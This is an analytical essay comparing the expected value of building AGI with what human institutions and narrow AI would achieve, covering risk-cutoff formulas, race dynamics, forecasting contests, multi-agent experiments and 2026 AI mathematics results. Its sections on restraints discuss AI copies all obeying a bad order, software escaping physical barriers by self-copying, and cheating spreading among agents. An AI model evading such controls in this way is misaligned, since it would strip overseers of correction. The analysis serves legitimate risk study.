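# Whether to Build Artificial General Intelligence: Costs and Benefits Compared with What Human Institutions Can Achieve

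## What is being compared, and the arithmetic of the choice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it. Supporters expect it to raise living standards, cure diseases and speed up science. Critics and many supporters think it could end in disaster, possibly human extinction.

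In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers say they believe the benefits of building AGI outweigh the risks if developers take precautions. They point out that never building it would be perfectly safe but would mean "giving up on the massive benefits". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds AGI, everyone dies, and they want a worldwide ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive is due to die within decades.

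The case for taking the risk of building AGI depends on how much it would add to what people would achieve anyway. Medicine, science and the economy have long been improving through universities, firms and governments, lately with help from specialised AI, and they would presumably keep improving without AGI.

### The terms, and where AI stands

People disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its score weights ten mental abilities, drawn from the theory behind modern intelligence tests, at 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*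 (2026) objects that human thinking is not really general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

Defining AGI by the work it can do is more useful for weighing costs and benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues note that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system could score 100% and still do little for cancer research.

As of December 2026, the best public systems can solve very hard mathematics problems and do much computer work without help, but their abilities are uneven. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath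 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) interprets the pattern as showing that systems do well when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fail when the process is long and the goal is vague.

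Whether Astra counts as AGI matters less here than one might expect, because anyone who thinks AGI already exists still has to decide whether to develop it further. The same arithmetic applies to that decision.

Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is rapid if it lasts months or a few years. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues for expecting a short takeoff on the grounds that humans have probably not reached the maximum possible intelligence, so AI need not stop at their level. Its example is a program that started with only the rules of Go, chess or shogi and became superhuman at each within 24 hours. But the program got instant, unambiguous feedback from these games, which AI would not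 get from a clinical trial.

This report compares AGI with human institutions, the lasting arrangements by which people act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* lists governments, universities, hospitals, business corporations and legal systems among them, and describes such an institution as a structure of interdependent roles that typically outlasts the people who fill them. Institutions are a large part of why groups can solve problems that no member could solve alone, an ability called collective intelligence. Institutions can also use narrow AI, AI built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

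The baseline is what institutions and narrow AI would achieve if nobody built AGI. Government economists call a similar baseline "business as usual". HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British manual for judging public projects, stresses that this does not mean doing nothing, because people go on pursuing their aims with the means they have. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are "deadweight", and only the rest, the "additionality", counts in a project's favour.

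### Three questions that often get mixed up

Would AGI be good? Would it be better than what people would achieve without it? If so, should anyone build it now or later?

Whether AGI would do good, whether the good it adds is worth the risk, and whether to build it now are separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose AGI would deliver a cure for some disease in 2040 and ordinary research would deliver the same cure in 2050. AGI would be good for patients, but it would add only ten years of earlier treatment, not the whole value of the cure. Even if those ten years were worth some risk, it might still be better to wait until the risk was smaller.

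Google DeepMind's argument moves rather quickly from claiming that AGI would be good to claiming that it would be better than what human institutions can achieve. Its researchers list higher living standards, deeper knowledge and lower barriers to innovation as benefits, but institutions already produce all of these to some degree. Forgoing AGI would therefore mean losing only the additional benefits. These might be enormous, but advocates have to show that they would be.

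Most work on the ethics of AGI concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue goals consistent with human values, and takes for granted that AGI is worth having. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the long-term evolutionary value of general intelligence is itself uncertain, and that the builders therefore bear the burden of showing that the risks are manageable. It does not call for a prohibition. However, assigning the burden of proof does not settle how much risk would be justified if the builders met it.

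### The cutoff

Let A be the value of the future if AGI succeeds and B the value of the baseline. Let p be the probability that building ends in a catastrophe worth zero. The obvious example is extinction, which is one kind of existential risk. Existential risks also include any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Building gives A with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)A. That beats the baseline if

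(1 − p)A > B.

Dividing by A and rearranging gives

p < 1 − B/A.

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which building still has the higher expected value.

If A is 100 and the baseline is worth 40, the cutoff is 1 − 40/100, or 60%. If the baseline is worth 90, the cutoff is 10%, even though AGI is equally good and equally dangerous in both cases. The better human institutions are at getting what people want, the less risk it makes sense to accept for AGI, and if they could match AGI, no risk would be worth taking.

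One can also write the cutoff as (A − B)/A, which is the Treasury's additionality as a share of the whole value of success. This form shows why a high baseline makes the answer so sensitive to small changes in B. If A is 100, raising B from 40 to 45 lowers the cutoff only slightly, from 60% to 55%, but raising B from 90 to 95 halves it, from 10% to 5%.

So an error about the baseline can decide whether building AGI looks worthwhile. HM Treasury warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes action look too attractive, and that underestimating them does the opposite. Officials get baselines wrong in cases much easier than AGI. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, graded how well US agencies had described the baseline for 72 new rules between 2008 and 2010. The average score was 2.4 out of 5, and for 19 of the rules the agency either gave no clear baseline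 or asserted one without evidence.

The baseline, a world without AGI, also carries risk. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now or live with a small daily risk that adds up. The operation's danger corresponds to transition risk, the one-off danger of introducing AGI, which is p in the formula. The disease corresponds to background risk, the danger that accumulates each year without AGI, for instance from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. B should account for background risk. Suppose the world without AGI would be worth 95 if it survived but had a 20% chance of destroying itself. Then B is 0.8 × 95, or 76, and the cutoff rises from 5% to 24%.

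Good institutions therefore affect the calculation in more than one way. They raise B by making progress and by keeping background risk down, which lowers the cutoff. But a competent regulator might also make the launch of AGI safer, which lowers p. With B at 90, a regulator who brought p down from 15% to 5% would turn a bad bet into a good one. It seems quite possible that a well-run society would need AGI less and also be in a better position to build it.

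### What the rule leaves out

A catastrophe need not be worth exactly zero. It might kill many people and leave a damaged civilisation that recovers, or it might leave a world worse than an empty one, such as a permanent tyranny with suffering on a vast scale. If the bad outcome has value C, the cutoff becomes (A − B)/(A − C). With A still at 100:

| Value of the bad outcome (C) | Cutoff if B = 40 | Cutoff if B = 90 |
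|---|---|---|
| 20 (partial recovery) | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0 (extinction) | 60% | 10% |
| −50 (worse than extinction) | 40% | 6.7% |

AGI that works as intended can still do harm by putting people out of work or giving a few people too much power. These losses reduce A. Lowering A from 100 to 95 barely changes the cutoff when B is 40, but roughly halves it, to about 5%, when B is 90.

The rule also compares only building now with never building, while most real proposals lie somewhere in between. Take A = 100, B = 40 and a present risk of 20%. Building now is worth 80, twice the baseline, and the risk is far below the cutoff of 60%. Now suppose a ten-year delay would halve the risk but lose 5 units of value through postponed benefits and deaths in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 90 − 5 = 85, so building now is a mistake even though the risk is below the cutoff.

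An expected value can hide who gains and who loses, because a large gain to one group can cancel a ruinous loss to another. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that a policy can look good on average while exposing a minority to catastrophic loss or concentrating control in ways that are hard to reverse. It proposes reporting expected gains and possible losses side by side, with minimum standards that must be met whatever the gains elsewhere. Attitudes to risk also differ. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, has a model that weighs growth against extinction and yields cutoffs as high as one in three. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he says that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poorer countries might also accept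 more risk than rich ones, since extra income is worth more to them.

Perhaps the most awkward omission so far is that somebody else may build AGI anyway. B has stood for a world without AGI, which is the right baseline for humanity deciding as a whole but not for a single company or government. Suppose B is 90 and a rival is certain to build with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If a more careful company holds back, the result is a world worth 80. If it can build first with a 15% risk, and so stop the rival, the result is a world worth 85. From its own position the company should build, even though 15% is above the 10% that humanity should accept and the world ends up with 85 when it could have had 90.

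*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker version of this with players who care only about their own returns. A leader in the race has two thresholds for the value of AGI. Above the "survival" threshold, the expected gain from deploying exceeds the expected loss from ruin. Above the "preemption" threshold, deploying first is better than letting the rival win. The damage from a catastrophe raises the survival threshold but doesn't affect the preemption threshold, because the loser of the race would suffer it too. If the damage is large enough, the preemption threshold is lower than the survival threshold, and a rational player deploys at values between the two while expecting a loss. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". The result depends on the rivals having no way to bind each other, and an agreement that both could verify would restore the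 baseline of 90.

### Putting numbers on A and B

Analysts have to build A and B from judgements about what a life is worth, how much the future counts and whose future to consider, because nobody can observe A or B directly.

The value of a statistical life is the money value of preventing one expected death, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure comes from small risks that leave the rest of society intact, so applying it to extinction extrapolates far beyond those risks.

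Discounting gives future benefits less weight than present ones. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets the standard yearly rate at 3.5%: 0.5 points for impatience, 1 for unpredictable catastrophes and 2 because people will probably be richer and need the money less. At that rate, £100 in thirty years counts as about £36 today. For gains in health and length of life the rate is 1.5%, which makes it £64. The Treasury has since announced a cut in the standard rate to 3%, as the radio station WDEZ reported on its website. Freeman and Groom (2026) had recommended that figure in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. For the largest, transformational projects, which would surely include AGI, they advised against relying on any set rate and asked for an explicit analysis of welfare. An analyst who puts background risk into B and then discounts at 3.5% counts some of the same catastrophes twice.

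Finally, the cutoff depends on who counts. A person-affecting view, in the sense Bostrom uses, considers only people who already exist. Most of them will die within decades if medicine advances at its usual pace, so B is low compared with a future in which AGI cures ageing, which is how Bostrom's simplest model gets a cutoff of 97%. An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live. If humanity would reach a long and good future without AGI, only somewhat later, then B on this view is nearly as large as A, and even a small chance of extinction is too much. If humanity would probably destroy itself first by some other means, B is low and the cutoff rises again.

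## Human organisations as the standard of comparison

Some writers think organised groups of people are already superintelligent. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued this in two lectures in late 2025. At Harvard he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can all do things that individuals can't, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. His example was Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers selected information about the whole production process, and the workers then found ways to improve their own steps. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so it mattered a lot what managers chose to tell them.

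At Columbia in December, Weyl said that "we are the superintelligence". The Columbia Data Science Institute reported that he wants AI to help people think together and sees the idea of a machine rival as a distraction from that.

*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that a hospital can treat many more illnesses than any one person in it. It presents organisations as historical examples of people creating something that outperforms them and then trying to control it, but leaves open how closely organisations resemble the superintelligence that worries AI researchers.

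Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Today's corporations and states are collective intelligences, but they can't be collective superintelligences by this definition because they are themselves existing systems.

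A comment below the AI Impacts analysis proposes a harsher test for superintelligence. People should be unable to find a better way to reach a superintelligent agent's goals than the one it chose, just as an amateur can't improve on a modern chess program's moves. Corporations fail this test easily, since share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or abandons a mistake that many investors had recognised for years. A reply to the comment argues that efficiency is relative, and that we can still learn something from organisations about restraining powerful agents. Both points seem right. An organisation can do things far beyond any of its members and still make mistakes that an outsider can see.

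Weyl's argument matters for the baseline even if one rejects his use of the word. An AI that outperforms a skilled person has not yet outperformed a drug company or a university. Comparing AGI with one person makes the baseline look too low and therefore the risk cutoff too high.

### What groups do well and badly

The most obvious advantage of a group is division of labour. Even making a pencil takes more skills than anyone has time to learn, so people specialise and trade. Groups can also search in parallel. Twenty laboratories can try twenty approaches to a problem at once, and everyone can use the one that works. Groups can also preserve knowledge for longer than a human life. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and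 in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

Groups also catch errors. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which groups of four solved logic problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. In a 1924 experiment by Gordon, a group's average estimate of an object's weight was more accurate than individual estimates.

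Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of n people has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors are unrelated, their correlation ρ is 0, and the average of 100 estimates is typically off by a tenth as much as a single estimate. If ρ is 0.5, the average is off by 71% as much, and adding more people barely helps. Averaging therefore improves accuracy more when people make different errors, which will matter for AI.

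Working together gets harder as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. Hierarchies reduce the number of conversations needed, but managers then have to work from summaries. In a 1952 experiment by Taylor and Faust, groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than groups of two. Familiarity may matter more than numbers for some tasks. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that groups whose members had worked together before detected lies better than newly formed groups.

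People in a group also want different things. Departments protect their budgets, and companies hide failed experiments that their rivals then repeat. Weyl adds that people who privately agree may be unable to act together if they don't know that they agree. He thinks social media has made this worse by amplifying divisive voices.

Finally, adding people cannot speed up a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before, so a group of any size is a poor substitute for a faster mind on this kind of problem. Suppose a job takes one person 100 days, 20 of which are spent on steps that must be done in order. With n people and no time lost to coordination, it takes 20 + 80/n days. Eighty people need 21 days, and no number of people can do it in less than 20. A single mind working ten times as fast would finish in 10 days if it never had to wait for something slow, such as cells growing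 in a dish.

### What AI has that organisations lack

Training another surgeon takes more than a decade, but once a company has trained an AI, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Each copy starts with everything the original learned. The copies can work at high speed without tiring, and adding another takes only computing time. Evans and colleagues describe agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) splitting into copies, giving each copy part of a problem and then combining the results.

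One AGI with the ability of a skilled person would therefore add very little to a world with billions of people in it. AGI's value beyond what human organisations can achieve would come from cheap copies, speed and perhaps ideas that no ordinary group would have found. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence so far for such ideas.

Evans and colleagues expect the next large gains in intelligence to come from societies of people and AI agents, and think it almost certainly wrong that a single mind will raise itself to godlike intelligence. They argue that earlier leaps, such as language and writing, came from new ways of connecting minds, while the individual brain stayed much the same. They also cite their own research on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which produce something like a debate between different perspectives as they work through a problem.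 Amplifying this back-and-forth improved accuracy on hard problems.

In *The Case for General Collective Intelligence Rather than Artificial General Intelligence*, Andy Williams proposes "general collective intelligence", a system that would organise people or AIs into a single intelligence with vastly greater problem-solving ability. Williams argues that it would matter far more than AGI and might be needed to get AGI's benefits without a catastrophe.

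The historical argument is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out a single powerful system. Evolution could not make one brain a thousand times faster or copy its contents, so connecting brains was the main route open to it. Petter Holme (2026) argues in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups also produce collective stupidity, and that falling returns in science suggest collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with size. He would rather drop analogies with human society altogether, because AI need not continue to resemble it.

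### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting is one of the few fields in which AI systems and groups of human experts regularly answer the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments with questions about the future, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026, 173 AI forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It picked a team of the ten best bots based on their results on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 could not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

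A score of zero means that the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the professionals were better:

| Season | Bot team's score | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, reported on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), was nearly a draw between the professionals and the bots. The professionals still did well individually, and four of the ten beat every bot. Adding members to a group does not automatically improve it, even if they are cheap. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten bots. Metaculus had seen the same pattern in the spring and thought the weaker bots were dragging the larger teams down.

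ForecastBench, another ongoing test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Comparing the best system, made by Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. On market questions, that system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

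The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, however, and had to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had seldom updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is strong here because a test of people who did not work as a team leaves out much of what an organisation adds.

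A market is arguably a better example of a human institution than a panel of ten, since it combines information from anyone willing to bet. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasts of 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been given. None demonstrably beat the price after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. An AI that gets its forecasts from a market relies on the market's intelligence and would do worse if people stopped trading.

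Bots have also overtaken most of the crowd in open competitions. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a bot run by Metaculus placed 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research. A year later, bots held five of the top ten places in the August standings, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes this to the speed and amount of research bots can do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and one bot read election results in Amharic for a single question. He thinks human judgement is generally better, but that people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do.

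AI has therefore roughly caught up with small teams of experts at forecasting, and is much faster. But existing systems achieved this, so it raises the baseline for judging AGI as well as expectations of AGI. People can use these systems too. In one experiment with 991 people, cited in the Metaculus review, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate.

The tests also do not cover the forecasts that matter most for large decisions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks whether AI can make conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. The decision whether to build AGI depends on these forecasts, which are hard to score because only one of the alternatives happens.

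### Organisations made of AI agents

Experiments from 2026 suggest that groups of AI agents have many of the usual failings of human groups. Without those failings, AI organisations would have a large advantage over human ones.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave software projects to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One project was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents could not meet both of their goals, which were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The researchers took the single agent's compromise as their standard.

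Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second project, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Greater ability did not reliably make the teams safer, and their behaviour would have been hard to predict from tests of single agents.

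The researchers blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else, which social psychologists know from studies of bystanders in emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole sepsis program, and when they saw harm, they were less likely to fix it. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The explanation was weaker for the news project, where it held up consistently for only one model.

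Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write a safety document for all of them. A human safety engineer would find these measures familiar. The study covered only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

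*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents with different users who had to share something. It tested five models in 77 scenarios, comparing teams in which each user had their own agent to a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget for overnight computing. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best possible plan, while the coordinator reached 64%. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

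When AI personal assistants placed a group order, one user made a special request. Somebody nearly always sent it to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had seen it only about half to two-thirds of the time. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the orders that Opus 5 had got wrong, while rerunning them fixed 45%. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference.

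Agents built on the same model may also lack the variety that makes crowds useful. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose between routes after the same traffic warning. The people spread out, while the agents kept avoiding the emptier road. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than an hour, and none of the agents did. The averaging formula implies something like this, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

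AI organisations may still prove much easier to repair than human ones. In a simulated clinic, a few extra instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams at booking urgent patients from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Changing how a real hospital works takes far longer than editing a prompt. But the researchers knew what had gone wrong and controlled every agent. When agents with many different owners interact outside a simulation, there may be nobody with that knowledge or control, and cheating can also spread among the agents.

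### Would the same restraints work?

Human organisations are powerful and sometimes dangerous, but laws, courts, auditors, elections and competitors have some success in keeping them under control. Evans and colleagues want similar institutions for AI. A courtroom works because "judge" and "jury" are defined roles no matter who fills them, and Evans and colleagues think AI agents could also have roles and check one another. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system. The safety lead's success in experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues gives the idea some support.

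Other restraints depend on organisations being made up of people. Executives can go to prison, and employees can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist. Thousands of copies of one model might all obey the same bad order, or all make the same mistake when checking it. An AI auditor is useful only to the extent that it fails differently from the system it audits, so using models from different developers would help.

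AI Impacts points out that physical barriers can stop people but are less reliable against software, which can spread by copying itself. Speed is also a problem, because courts and regulators can take years to deal with a company, and they usually have that time because the company also moves at human speed. AI Impacts asks whether all controls weaken as a group becomes more intelligent. History can only partly answer this, since regulators and those they regulate have always had the same kind of brain.

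Copying and speed would probably account for much of what AGI could add to the baseline, but they also weaken these restraints. A higher value for success (A) would then tend to come with a higher probability of catastrophe (p), so it would be a mistake to raise A without also raising p.

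## Mathematics in autumn 2026: what AI added to a human research community

Mathematics is the clearest test so far of whether AI can do something that a human institution had not managed to do. Mathematicians publish their results and keep lists of unsolved problems, some of them more than a century old, so an AI that solves a problem on those lists has done more than match a skilled professional.

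In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several hundred open problems in mathematics. The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades (*Open No More*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The three results below are among the most important.

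### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard formula for estimating their number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

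Mathematicians had proved many related results, but not the hypothesis itself. André Weil proved a version for curves over finite number systems around 1940, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary argument for some of those curves. In August 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, raised a lower bound in a question closely related to the original problem from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic described this as an unintended by-product of a request about the hypothesis itself, and did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof.

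On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into three stages. The hard stage shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a bound only slightly higher than the square root of x, over long ranges of x. A nontrivial zero of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line would make the sums exceed that bound, so there are none there. These zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

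Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of their collaboration. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One of Claude's suggestions was to apply a theta lift, an operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another, about √x times in a row for primes up to x. For primes up to a trillion, that is about a million times. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

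### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Solving a 3-SAT problem means finding out whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 100 variables there are more than 10^30 combinations of values. Over several decades researchers had found methods that take roughly 1.31^n steps for n variables, compared with 2^n for trying every combination.

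In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that any further improvement would be similarly limited. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Computer scientists then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too.

OpenAI's refutation, released on 26 October, is a method that takes roughly

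2^(n · log log n / √log n)

steps, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it also counts the solutions. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false.

Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later. The company says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, or word fragments, in the process, about the length of a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

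### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, his method lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work had brought it down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest achievable exponent to be 2. It can't be lower than that, because the result has n² entries.

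OpenAI's October batch contained a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent as close as one likes to 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constants, that means a billion operations, compared with three billion for an exponent of 2.37. On 24 November OpenAI followed it with a proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), and adds that outside researchers have re-proved the October method. AI had therefore found the best possible exponent, which people had sought for more than half a century and many had expected to be 2.

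### What people contributed

The amount of human guidance varied a lot. According to Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, whose coverage Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude as an expert, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

But even a result found without guidance draws on what people had already written. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the Riemann proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper lists 92 earlier works, including a 2024 proof by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski that links the supposed hardness of a search problem to a conjecture about tensors, the many-dimensional tables behind fast matrix multiplication.

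AI companies have not always acknowledged the human work their results depend on. On 26 October OpenAI also released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

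A similar overlap occurred in September, when OpenAI solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their work to a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Overlooking earlier work is unfair to the people who did it, and it also distorts the comparison with a world without AGI by making AI's contribution seem larger than it was.

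People also built the means of checking proofs. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of definitions and theorems. Without an agreed statement, a computer could have certified 17 million lines that proved a slightly different theorem.

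The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. By then, experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checking programs, written in different languages, had accepted every step, and two of these programs have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

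### Why mathematics suits AI

A great advantage of mathematics is that checking an answer can cost far less than finding it. Suppose each attempt at a problem costs g to produce and v to check, and succeeds with probability q. The expected cost of one correct answer is then

(g + v)/q.

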